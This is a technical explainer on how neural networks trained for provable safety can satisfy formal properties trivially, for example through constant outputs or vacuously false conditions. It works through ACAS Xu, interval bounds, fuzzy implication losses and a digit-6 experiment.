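# Degenerate solutions when neural networks are trained for provable safety and accuracy

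## Safety properties, proofs and the two training goals

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Testing the network on further examples gives some confidence in it, but tests can't cover the effectively infinite number of possible inputs, and in an aircraft or a car a single bad output can cause serious harm. Researchers have therefore developed methods that prove a statement about the output for every input in some region, and training methods that adjust the weights until such a proof succeeds.

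For some safety statements, training a network to be provably safe can produce a degenerate solution, which is a network that satisfies the statement but has discarded the information it needs for its task. In the extreme case, it gives the same safe answer for every input. The proof is easy and correct, but the network is useless. How this can happen depends on exactly what the proof covers and what it leaves to the training examples.

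### A region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs

Safety properties have a standard form, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set out in a survey of proof methods. Take a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs. The property is

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

or in words: whenever the input lies in the region X, the output lies in the allowed set Y.

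*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example from driving. A car's radar measures a nearby object's relative speed v, between −5 and 5, and its angle θ, between −π and π. Speed is positive when the object is getting closer. The network uses these two numbers to compute a score for Report and a score for Ignore, and the car acts on the higher one. The property is that the car must not ignore an object in front of it that is stationary or approaching. *ART* defines "stationary or approaching" as v in [0, 5] and "in front" as θ in [0.5, 2.5], so X is a rectangle. Y is the set of score pairs in which Report scores higher than Ignore.

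Accuracy is the share of a finite list of labelled examples on which the network gives the right answer. The safety property needs no labels and covers a continuum of points, but it doesn't constrain the network outside X, and X here takes up only about a sixth of the input space by area. The network can learn what to do about objects behind the car, or moving away from it, only from examples.

High accuracy does not guarantee safety. Lin and colleagues also examine an existing network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It was right on 99.87% of the test examples but satisfied only 328 of the 500 safety properties that came with the dataset.

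### Aircraft collision avoidance: properties without labels

The usual benchmark for such properties is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. This size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) formulated ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them.

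Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system picks the advisory with the *lowest* score, the reverse of the usual convention.

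The ten properties differ widely in how many answers they permit. Under property 5, strong right must have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, so only one answer is permitted. Under properties 3 and 4, which cover an intruder directly ahead and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, clear of conflict must not have the lowest score, so any of the four turns is permitted. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes this freedom as typical of controllers, since engineers usually want to rule out the unsafe action without dictating the action in every situation.

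Property 2 is even weaker, requiring only that clear of conflict not have the highest score, meaning the worst of the five options, when the intruder is distant and much slower. Lin and colleagues paraphrase the rule as a duty to advise clear of conflict, which is considerably stronger than the formal text. Katz and colleagues found violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, and describe them as acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. Properties 3 and 4 held on all 42 networks they tested.

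The original training data for ACAS Xu are not public, which affects every accuracy figure for it. Lin and colleagues, and Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) in *SpecRepair*, therefore sample inputs uniformly and label them with the original network's outputs. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the original network, even where that network is wrong, so a network that corrects an unsafe advisory can lose accuracy.

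The ACAS Xu benchmark is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 problems from it, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved property 1 on 41 networks in about 110 hours of computation, and their runs on the other four timed out.

### Local robustness: properties with labels

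No simple range of pixel values corresponds to "cat" in the way that a range of input values corresponds to "intruder directly ahead", so work on image classifiers mostly uses local robustness. The region X is a small ball around one labelled example, typically all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The allowed set Y contains the outputs in which the correct label has the highest score. Each labelled example gives one property.

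Definitions of robustness differ in which label the network must give throughout the ball. Katz and colleagues require only that every point get the same label as the centre, even if that label is wrong. Flinkow and colleagues distinguish this stability from robustness with respect to the true label, and note that most verification work uses the latter. When the definition uses the true label, safety and accuracy overlap, because the example lies inside its own ball and a network that satisfies the property must classify it correctly. Stability alone does not guarantee this, and neither do the ACAS Xu properties. Certified accuracy, the standard measure for classifiers, uses the true label. It is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball.

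### Bounding a network by intervals

A proof has to deal with all of X at once. The cheapest way is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from the limits on the input. The Report/Ignore network is small enough to do by hand. Its first layer computes

p₁ = v + 0.5θ and p₂ = v − θ.

An activation function called ReLU then replaces negative values by zero, giving q₁ = max(p₁, 0) and q₂ = max(p₂, 0). The second layer produces the scores:

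Report = q₁ − q₂ and Ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂.

These starting weights, which have not yet been trained for safety, are bad. For an approaching object in front of the car, with v = 4 and θ = 1, Report gets 1.5 and Ignore gets 5.25.

Now let v range over [0, 5] and θ over [0.5, 2.5]. The upper limit of a sum uses the upper limit of each term with a positive weight and the lower limit of each term with a negative weight; the lower limit uses the opposite. So p₂ = v − θ lies between 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and ReLU raises the lower limit to 0. The table shows the results of applying this method through the network, alongside the true range, which is easy to calculate exactly for a network this small.

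| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| q₁ | [0.25, 6.25] | [0.25, 6.25] |
| q₂ | [0, 4.5] | [0, 4.5] |
| Report | [−4.25, 6.25] | [0.25, 3.75] |
| Ignore | [0.125, 7.625] | [0.125, 7.125] |
| Largest lead of Ignore over Report | 11.875 | 6.375 |

The upper limit of Ignore minus the lower limit of Report is 7.625 − (−4.25) = 11.875. This bound is sound, meaning that no input in the region can give Ignore a larger lead over Report, because every step of the calculation keeps all the values that can occur, though it may add some that cannot.

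It is also loose, because the interval method treats q₁ and q₂ as independent even though both depend on v. The Report score's lower limit of −4.25 combines the smallest q₁, which needs an object at speed 0, with the largest q₂, which needs an object at speed 5. No object has both speeds. The last row repeats the error by pairing the best case for Ignore with the worst case for Report, which come from different inputs.

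The bound of 11.875 can be tightened. The lead of Ignore over Report equals 2q₂ − 0.5q₁, and applying interval arithmetic to that single expression lowers the bound to 8.875. Lin and colleagues instead cut the region in half along each dimension. The upper bounds on the lead in the four quarters range from 3.125 to 9.125, so no input in the region can produce a lead of 11.875.

### Safe, certified and undecided

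The true largest lead is 6.375, so the network violates its property, and a better proof method would not help. A milder property, that the score for Report is never negative, does hold on the same rectangle, where the table gives a minimum of 0.25. The interval bound of −4.25 is too loose to prove this, and even after the cut into quarters, two of the lower limits are still −1.75. The network is therefore safe in this respect but not certified, because neither a sound bound nor a complete proof has shown that it is safe. More generally, Liu and colleagues observe that when a method overestimates the set of possible outputs, that set can extend outside Y even though all the real outputs lie inside Y.

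Given enough time, a complete method always determines whether a property holds. Here it would establish that p₁ is positive throughout the region, so only the second ReLU switches, at v = θ. Report equals 1.5θ when v is at least θ, and v + 0.5θ otherwise. Both expressions are linear, so checking the corners of each piece finishes the proof. However, a network with n ReLU neurons needs 2ⁿ cases in the worst case, and Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete. Their Reluplex algorithm does far better than the worst case on ACAS Xu by splitting the problem into cases only where necessary.

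For larger networks, the undecided cases still make a visible difference. Ladner and colleagues describe six recent image classifiers trained for certified robustness, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of them were trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and had to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The standard version reached 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, while a wider version reached 85.37% and 60.28%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the standard version and 14.33% for the wider one, so the wider network may not have traded robustness for accuracy. If it is robust on most of its undecided images, it could be the more robust of the two.

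Proofs from verification tools need some caution, because the guarantees hold for exact arithmetic and most tools compute with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues measured and limited the rounding error in Reluplex but say that this does not guarantee soundness. At the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. These faults come from software and arithmetic and are separate from the looseness of a sound bound.

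### The safety loss and the accuracy loss

Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly computes a number called the loss and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. Lin and colleagues turn a property into a loss by measuring how far an output lies from the allowed set. For Report and Ignore, this distance is zero if Report is ahead. Otherwise it is Ignore's lead divided by √2, which is the distance from the pair of scores to the line where they are equal. At v = 4 and θ = 1, Ignore leads by 3.75, so the distance is 3.75/√2, or about 2.65.

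The safety loss is the largest such distance over all outputs within the bounds, here 11.875/√2, or about 8.40. When it is zero, every output within the bounds is allowed, so the network is certified. A tie between the scores also gives zero, although the property strictly requires Report to be ahead. A positive safety loss can come from a real violation, from slack in the bounds, or, as here, from both.

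Some training methods instead search for the input with the worst violation and use the distance at that input. Flinkow and colleagues use a gradient-based search. The true worst case lies between the value a search finds and a sound bound. In the example, the point v = 4, θ = 1 gives a lead of 3.75, the true value is 6.375 and the interval bound is 11.875. Zero loss therefore means only that the search found no violation, so certification still needs a separate proof.

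The bounds depend on the weights, so training can lower the safety loss either by improving the outputs or by tightening the bounds. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a training method that relies on the second effect. Interval bounds can be quite loose for networks in general, but training with a suitable loss and schedule adapted the networks so that the bounds became tight.

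The accuracy loss is the ordinary training loss on labelled examples. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, averaged over the examples. It depends only on the network's behaviour at those examples. The safety loss for Report and Ignore uses no labels and never rewards the network for choosing Ignore.

There are two basic ways to pursue both goals together. A penalty adds the safety loss, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, to the accuracy loss, so that training minimises

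accuracy loss + λ · safety loss.

Under a constraint, training minimises the accuracy loss only among networks whose safety loss is zero. No gain in accuracy can outweigh a violation, though a training run may still fail to find a network that meets the constraint. A penalty does allow a large enough gain in accuracy to outweigh a remaining violation, and how large the gain must be depends on λ.

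## Constant outputs that satisfy a safety property

A network that reports every object satisfies the Report/Ignore property, because the property only forbids ignoring some objects. The network's output does not need to depend on speed or angle. A short calculation before training can show whether a constant output would satisfy a given set of properties.

### The intersection condition

Take s properties, where property i requires f(x) to lie in Yᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and suppose that no Xᵢ is empty. Let f give the same output vector c for every input. Then f satisfies all s properties if and only if

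c ∈ Y₁ ∩ Y₂ ∩ … ∩ Yₛ.

A constant output c satisfies a safety property exactly when c lies in every allowed set. Each region contains at least one input, and the output there is c, so the property can hold only if c lies in every allowed set. Conversely, if c lies in every allowed set, no input can produce a forbidden output. This condition does not depend on the regions, so a constant that satisfies a property on a small rectangle also satisfies it on the whole input space.

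The condition is weaker for functions in general. At each input x, only the allowed sets of the properties whose regions contain x need a point in common. A function can therefore satisfy two properties that require different outputs in separate regions, although no constant function can.

Almost any network can output a constant c if the weights of its last layer are set to zero and that layer's biases (the numbers it adds after multiplying by its weights) are set to c. A constant output is the extreme case of a degenerate solution. Other ways to satisfy a property while discarding what the task needs are making the condition of an if-then rule false everywhere and keeping a controller inactive. A constant network would be a good solution if the task had the same right answer for every input.

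### Reporting every object

Any constant pair of scores with Report higher than Ignore satisfies the safety property. If the last layer's four weights are zero and its biases are 1 for Report and 0 for Ignore, interval bound propagation gives bounds of [1, 1] and [0, 0]. Ignore's score minus Report's is therefore at most −1, and the safety loss is zero. These bounds are exact for an input region of any size.

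Suppose that Report is the right answer inside the property's region, Ignore is right everywhere else, and the test inputs are uniformly distributed. A network that always reports satisfies the property but is right only about 16% of the time, because the region covers about 16% of the input space. A network that always ignores is right 84% of the time but violates the property. The constant baseline, which is the accuracy of the best network that always gives the same answer, is therefore 84%, far above the accuracy of the safe constant network.

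Lin and colleagues built their example network without biases, so it outputs (0, 0), a tie, when the last layer's weights are all zero. The safety loss is then zero even though the tie violates the strict inequality. Their theorem that an output at distance zero from the allowed set satisfies the property is true only when the set includes its boundary. Requiring Report to lead by at least a margin m > 0 fixes the problem, because the tie is then at distance m/√2 from the allowed set.

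The only constant a ReLU network without biases can output is zero, because doubling its inputs doubles its outputs. It can still choose the same answer for every input while its scores vary. One example keeps the first layer unchanged and sets Report = q₁ and Ignore = 0. Inside the region, q₁ is at least 0.25, so interval bounds prove the property. Outside the region, Ignore never scores higher than Report, though the two tie at zero when v is at most −0.5θ. If ties go to Report, the car reports everything.

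Lin and colleagues trained the example network until its safety loss reached zero, which took 11 iterations and required dividing the region into 76 pieces. They don't give its accuracy, so the trained network could still ignore harmless objects, or it could report everything.

### One advisory for every encounter

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) uses property 3 of ACAS Xu to illustrate that "safety need not imply accuracy". Katz and colleagues published a formal list of all ten properties, so each can be checked for constant outputs that satisfy it.

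Property 1 caps the score for clear of conflict at 1,500. Properties 2 to 4 only keep that score from being the highest (property 2) or the lowest, which would make it the advice (properties 3 and 4). Now let a network output these scores for every input:

clear of conflict 0, weak left −1, weak right 1, strong left 1, strong right 1.

The clear-of-conflict score is below 1,500, lower than three other scores and higher than one, so all four properties hold. The aircraft always turns gently left, whether or not another aircraft is near. Property 1 hardly restricts the advice because, as Leino and colleagues note, rescaling all the scores does not change the network's behaviour as a classifier.

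Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. In Katz and colleagues' notation, N(2,9) is the network for the second value of the previous advisory (weak left) and the ninth time value (100 seconds). Checking all 45 networks gives the following result.

| Network | Properties that apply | Constant advice that satisfies them |
|---|---|---|
| 40 networks | Only some or all of 1–4 | Weak left |
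| N(1,9) | 1, 7 | Weak left |
| N(2,9) | 1–4, 8 | Weak left |
| N(3,3) | 1–4, 9 | Strong left |
| N(1,1) | 1, 3–6 | None |
| N(4,5) | 1–4, 10 | None |

For N(1,1), property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left. Property 6 requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score when the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away and well off to one side. A constant output could satisfy both only if the two scores tied and both counted as lowest, but property 3 also applies to N(1,1) and forbids "clear of conflict" from being lowest. Properties 3 and 10 likewise rule out a constant output for N(4,5). For each of the other 43 networks, a constant output satisfies the full list of properties.

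Ties cause more trouble here than in the driving example. If all five scores are equal and below 1,500, an arbitrarily small change to them satisfies any one of the ten properties. The distance to every allowed set is therefore zero, even for N(1,1) and N(4,5), where no constant output satisfies the properties. Training that relied only on this distance could stop at this point, leaving a tie-breaking rule to choose the advice for every encounter. Leino and colleagues assume that no two scores are equal, and suggest perturbing them slightly where they are. Adding a margin to the loss, or checking the final network with strict inequalities, would also catch the problem.

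Constant outputs can satisfy properties that have been hard to prove or achieve for real networks. Katz and colleagues' solver timed out on property 7 and found an input at which the real N(2,9) violates property 8. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used four repair tools to try to make N(2,9) satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together, but none produced a network that passed verification within the three-hour limit. "Always weak left" satisfies all five, which can be proved by reading five biases. The repair is difficult because it must remove the violations while keeping the network's other behaviour.

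### Robust and useless classifiers

If robustness only means that the label must not change near an example, every constant classifier is robust at every example, for a ball of any size. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, which feeds any two inputs at most δ apart to two copies of the network and requires each score to differ by at most ε between the copies. A constant network satisfies this with ε = 0, the best possible value. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

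A constant classifier cannot satisfy a robustness property on every image if the property requires the correct label and the images come from more than one class. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image satisfies the property at any radius around each picture of a cat, but fails on every other picture because it misclassifies even the unperturbed image. Its certified accuracy equals the share of cats. With K classes of equal size, that is 1/K, or 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

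A classifier that always predicts the same one of K equally sized classes has an ordinary accuracy of 1/K. Its certified accuracy is the same, because every correct answer can be proved robust. In a results table, collapse therefore shows up as ordinary and certified accuracy that both equal the share of one class and stay there as the perturbation radius ε grows. When a proof method is too loose for a good network, ordinary accuracy stays well above certified accuracy.

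The intersection condition explains why labels help. With strict inequalities, the allowed sets for "cat" and "dog" have no point in common, so a constant output fails as soon as the examples include both. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues instead define the allowed set for class c by requiring the score for c to equal the maximum score, which permits ties. A network that gives all classes the same score therefore formally satisfies the robustness property for every label.

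### Networks that are constant only in places

A network that satisfies conflicting properties can't be constant, but it only has to use enough information to tell the properties' regions apart. For N(1,1), a network that uses only distance could advise a strong right turn at distances up to 1,800 feet and clear of conflict from 12,000 feet, switching somewhere in between. If its scores are also small, it satisfies properties 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which are all the ones listed for N(1,1). Yet it doesn't use the intruder's angle or heading or either aircraft's speed, so it gives the same advice whether a close intruder is on the right or the left.

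Other networks behave normally outside a property's region but give the same answer everywhere inside it. Whether this is a fault depends on how many answers the property permits. Constant advice is correct in the region of property 5, which permits only one answer, but a network that always advises weak left in the region of property 3 fails to distinguish between the four turns that the property permits.

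Accuracy on a uniform test set would almost certainly not reflect this loss. Property 7 covers the full range of all five inputs, and the region of property 3 is about one part in 40 million of that volume. Lin and colleagues tested on 5,000 uniformly sampled points, so the chance that any of them falls in that region is about 1 in 8,000. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero, so its region has no volume and a uniform sample would never include a point from it.

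Robustness training aims for a constant label inside each small ball, and collapse occurs when the label is also constant across balls that should have different labels. Even the intended constancy can make explanations of a network's predictions empty. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, trains networks whose predictions have formal explanations, which are sets of input features that suffice to determine the prediction. If a network is robust to changes in all the features together, its prediction stays the same without any features being fixed, so every explanation is empty. Durand avoids this by enforcing robustness only for selected subsets of the features.

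### Other causes of low accuracy or missing proofs

A specification may be impossible to satisfy. In an example from Leino and colleagues, one rule requires the second of two scores to be higher whenever x is at most 0.5, and another requires the first to be higher whenever x is at least 0.5. Both rules apply at x = 0.5, so no output satisfies them. Robustness requirements conflict in the same way when the balls around two examples with different labels overlap.

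Leino and colleagues add a layer that corrects the network's outputs and abstains when it finds no permitted output. Abstaining everywhere would also be a constant solution, so their definition allows abstention only at inputs where every possible output breaks a rule.

A constant that satisfies a specification proves that the specification is satisfiable. The unsuccessful repairs of N(2,9) therefore can't be blamed on contradictory properties.

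Safety and accuracy conflict when a property permits some outputs at an input but none of them gives the correct label. According to Leino and colleagues, there is no conflict if every input has a permitted output that ranks the correct label first. A safe network must misclassify any input that has no such output, so the share of these inputs in the test set is the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Labels taken from an unsafe network can be enough to create this conflict, as they are at the input where the original N(2,9) violates property 8.

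Property 2 on its own never conflicts with accuracy. Leino and colleagues describe a network that ranks the correct advisory first and "clear of conflict" last. Moving "clear of conflict" up from last place satisfies the property without changing which advisory is ranked first.

The accuracy losses in ACAS Xu training look avoidable. Lin and colleagues made all 36 unsafe networks safe, with a mean accuracy of 96.10% against the original networks' labels. Only properties 1 to 4 apply to nearly all of these networks, and the regions they cover should together contain about one of the 5,000 test points. Almost all of the roughly 195 wrong answers per network are therefore on inputs that the properties don't restrict. Leino and colleagues' correction layer made the same 36 networks safe with an accuracy of 100.0%. The safety properties don't require the loss, which comes from using a limited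 sample to retrain weights that affect the whole input space.

Optimisation can also stop too early. On the vehicle collision benchmark, Lin and colleagues' training settled in a local minimum with 481 of the 500 properties certified and 96.83% accuracy. Leino and colleagues certified all 500 with 99.9% accuracy, so the 19 missing properties were compatible with the others and with high accuracy. However, their network has the extra correction layer, and Lin and colleagues' smaller architecture may not have been able to do the same.

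### Tests for collapse

The simplest test compares the network's accuracy with the constant baseline, which requires only the share of each class in the test set. An accuracy equal to the share of any class is suspicious, even when it is below the baseline, as with the car that reports everything. High accuracy means little without these shares, because a network that always advised clear of conflict would score 95% if that advice were right for 95% of the test set. Lin and colleagues do not report the shares for ACAS Xu, so their 96.10% accuracy cannot be compared with the baseline.

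Recall for a class is the share of its examples that the network labels correctly. A network that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for one class and 0 for all the others, so its average recall over K classes is 1/K, however unequal the class sizes are. In the 95% example, the average is 20%. Recall also helps detect the problem in the bias-free driving network, whose scores vary but which never chooses Ignore, so its recall for that class is 0.

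Output variance measures how much each score changes across the test inputs, and it can be computed without labels. It is zero when the output vector is constant. A small variance is harder to interpret, because dividing all the scores by a thousand shrinks it without changing any answer. It therefore makes sense to compare the variance with the typical gap between the best two scores, and to count how often the network gives each answer. To detect partial collapse, these checks have to use inputs sampled inside each property's region, since a sample from the whole input space may contain no points from that region.

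Low accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a repaired network has collapsed to constant outputs. In Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' experiments, the repaired N(2,7) passed verification but agreed with the original network on only 14.5% of the test points, while the median for successful repairs was 99.5%. Yet its scores differed from the original ones by only 0.15 on average, and the repaired N(2,8), with a difference of 0.14, agreed with its original on 99.6% of the points. Small shifts between nearly tied scores could explain the low agreement for N(2,7), and so could a misprint. A collapse would fit the small average difference only if the original scores barely varied. Counting how often the repaired network gives each advisory would show whether it had collapsed.

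## Conditional rules satisfied by never meeting the condition

A rule of the form "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A network that makes P false everywhere therefore satisfies the rule vacuously, without having to make Q true.

A network can satisfy a conditional rule by never meeting its condition when the condition is one of the network's own predictions. For example, a network that never recognises sharks satisfies the rule "If the network recognises a shark, it must also recognise a fish". The ACAS Xu properties are also conditional, but their conditions concern the input, such as the intruder's position, which the network cannot change. Flinkow and colleagues' training framework requires conditions to mention only the input and allows the network's output only in the conclusion.

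Rules like this are common in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logic, often to make up for missing labels.

### The gradient of a conditional rule

Let p be the probability that the network gives to P, and q the probability it gives to Q. A common choice for the rule's truth value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1 − p + pq. The loss is the shortfall from 1:

loss = p(1 − q).

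The loss p(1 − q) is zero if p = 0 or q = 1. Its slope is 1 − q with respect to p and −p with respect to q. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, gradient descent therefore pushes p down three times as strongly as it pushes q up (0.9 versus 0.3).

The gradient on q has magnitude p, so it shrinks as p falls. If gradient descent adjusted p and q directly in very small steps, (1 − q)² − p² would stay constant at 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. When p reached zero, 1 − q would be √0.72, or about 0.85, so q would have risen only from 0.1 to 0.15. The loss would then be zero even though the conclusion was still improbable. From any starting point where p + q is less than 1, p likewise reaches zero before q reaches 1.

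In a real network, p and q often come from a sigmoid, a function that maps a score to a value between 0 and 1. When the two pulls are measured on the scores, their ratio is (1 − p)/q, which is seven to one in this example.

Other formulas for the truth value distribute the pulls differently. The table applies five formulas from *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020), again at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1.

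| Name | Truth value of "if P then Q" | Pull to lower p | Pull to raise q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 1 − p + pq | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − p + q) | 1 | 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − p, q) | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen | 1 if p ≤ q, otherwise q/p | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The Gödel and Goguen formulas in the last two rows cause the opposite error. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the condition is almost certainly false and nothing needs correcting, yet the Gödel formula still pulls q up with a strength of 1, and the Goguen formula with a strength of 50.

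When a network's output breaks a conditional rule, lowering its confidence that the condition holds is often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues discuss a network that reports a non-black raven, against the rule that all ravens are black. Either the object is black or it is not a raven. The second is more likely, because non-black things that are not ravens far outnumber ravens. But that correction is wrong for the few objects that really are ravens.

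### Implication bias

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, give the problem a formal definition. Let I(x, y) be the rule's truth value when the condition has truth value x and the conclusion y. A loss based on I is implication-biased if there is a small δ > 0 such that, for every x in (0, δ), some y in [0, 1] gives

∂I/∂x < 0.

Under this definition, a formula is biased if training can still gain by making an almost false condition even more false. The Reichenbach formula is biased because its slope is −(1 − y), which is negative for every y below 1. The Łukasiewicz and Kleene-Dienes formulas are biased too. Because the definition leaves out the pull on the conclusion, it groups Łukasiewicz, which pulls equally on the condition and the conclusion, with Kleene-Dienes, which only lowers p when the condition is almost false. The definition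 identifies a very common feature of these losses but doesn't measure how much harm that feature does.

He and colleagues demonstrate the harm on four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape. The training data included labels for shape but not colour. The initial network predicted the colours correctly. After training with the Reichenbach loss and a single rule, either "if blue then circle" or "if circle then blue", it no longer predicted blue for any point. In one of the two runs it also got shapes wrong, despite the shape labels.

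They attribute this to the fact that most examples have nothing to do with the rule but still contribute to the gradient. Suppose that one image in ten meets the condition, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, and that p and q are both 0.05 for the other nine. The relevant image contributes 0.7 towards lowering p and 0.9 towards raising q, so on its own it favours the conclusion. Each of the others contributes 0.95 towards lowering p and 0.05 towards raising q. Because the network applies the same weights to all ten images, the totals matter, at 9.25 for lowering p and 1.35 for raising q.

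The nine irrelevant images have small losses, about 0.05 each against 0.63 for the relevant one. Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss (RILL), the proposed remedy, uses this difference. One version drops every loss below a threshold, which in the example leaves only the relevant image. Another squares the losses, which shrinks the small ones most and brings the total downward pull on p to 1.69 and the total upward pull on q to 1.18. A third squares only the losses below the threshold. No version changes the ratio of the two pulls on a single image, so at p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, p is still pulled down three times as hard as q is pulled up. RILL works only if the network already gives the relevant images a fairly high p.

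The main experiment arranged CIFAR-10 photographs into equations, with each of the ten classes standing for a digit. The hundred rules had the form "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, the third is 0 and the fourth is 7". When each class had one labelled image, accuracy was 19.0% with the Reichenbach loss, 67.9% with semantic loss and 85.8% with the threshold version of RILL. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the rules. For a single rule with independent p and q, it equals −log(1 − p + pq), which has the same three-to-one imbalance as the Reichenbach loss.

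The gain does not seem to come simply from weakening the rules. The Reichenbach loss and RILL had the same penalty weight, 0.7. Squaring shrinks the average rule loss, but the threshold version raises it by averaging only the losses that remain, and the squared and threshold versions both reached 85.8%. In a second experiment, with rules such as "if shark then fish" on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, RILL hardly helped. With one labelled image per class, its best version reached 23.6%, against 23.0% for training without rules, a difference smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

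### The digit-6 experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the shortcut in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the training images of a 6 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and instead gave the network a rule: if it classifies an image rotated 180 degrees as 9, it must classify the upright image as 6. A network that always answers 3 satisfies this rule because it never classifies a rotated image as 9.

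They compared their method with a baseline that had no rule and with five alternatives. One alternative, DL2, translates "or" into a product of losses. With a loss of p for making the condition false and 1 − q for making the conclusion true, the product is p(1 − q), the loss worked through above. The other four were semantic loss, DeepProbLog (which attaches a probabilistic logic program to the network) and two versions of a primal-dual method, which uses Lagrange multipliers. The satisfaction columns are for images of a 6, and all figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

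| Method | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | Condition false | Conclusion true | Accuracy on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 48.7 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Primal-dual, version 1 | 89.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 73.7 |
| Primal-dual, version 2 | 89.3 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 69.9 |
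| Li and colleagues | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 80.2 |

With DL2, the network satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes, always by making the condition false rather than by predicting 6. About a tenth of the test images are sixes, so a network that never answers 6 can't be much more than 90% accurate, and all the methods except the last stayed below that. These networks still recognise the other nine digits, so they are degenerate only for the class that the rule was supposed to teach.

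Without the rule, the condition was false on only 27.4% of the sixes. On the rest, the network gave some probability to 9 when the image was upside down, and the rule depends on this resemblance. DL2 removed most of the resemblance, with no benefit for the digit 6.

The damage barely affects MNIST accuracy, which falls from 89.4% to 89.3%. On USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, accuracy falls from 75.4% to 69.9%, and to 48.7% with semantic loss. DL2, semantic loss and the new method all satisfied the rule on 98.8% of the USPS sixes, so one cannot tell from that rate alone which network learned the digit.

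The new method's two rates on MNIST add up to more than 100% because the same image can count towards both. On about 48.5% of the sixes, the network recognised the upright 6 but did not classify the rotated image as 9. These cases are harmless because the rule's conclusion is true anyway.

### Dual variables for "and" and "or"

Li and colleagues first rewrite the rule as "not P, or Q". Each part gets a cost, S₁ for making P false and S₂ for making Q true, and the cost of the whole rule is

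min over τ₁, τ₂ of τ₁S₁ + τ₂S₂, with τ₁, τ₂ ≥ 0 and τ₁ + τ₂ = 1.

The dual variables τ₁ and τ₂ are weights that show how training is satisfying the rule. When τ₂ is close to 1, training is mainly adjusting the network to satisfy the conclusion. For "and", the minimum becomes a maximum, so the weight moves to the most violated part.

Both weights start at ½, so the initial pulls on p and q are 0.5 each. The pull on q is τ₂, so unlike under the product, it doesn't shrink merely because p falls. Gradient descent then shifts weight towards the part with the smaller S. When S₁ = p = 0.3 and S₂ = 1 − q = 0.9, that part is making the condition false, so the dual variables end up favouring the shortcut. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, they favour the conclusion.

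The method therefore has no built-in preference for the conclusion. Once the weights settle, the loss is the smaller of S₁ and S₂, which for this choice of S₁ and S₂ is the Kleene-Dienes loss. The method's success with the digit 6 must therefore depend on the path that training takes. A plausible explanation is that training on the labelled nines counteracts any decrease in p on images that look like a 9, while no label opposes the answer 6 on an upright six. The conclusion is then easier to change than the condition when the loss pulls equally on both.

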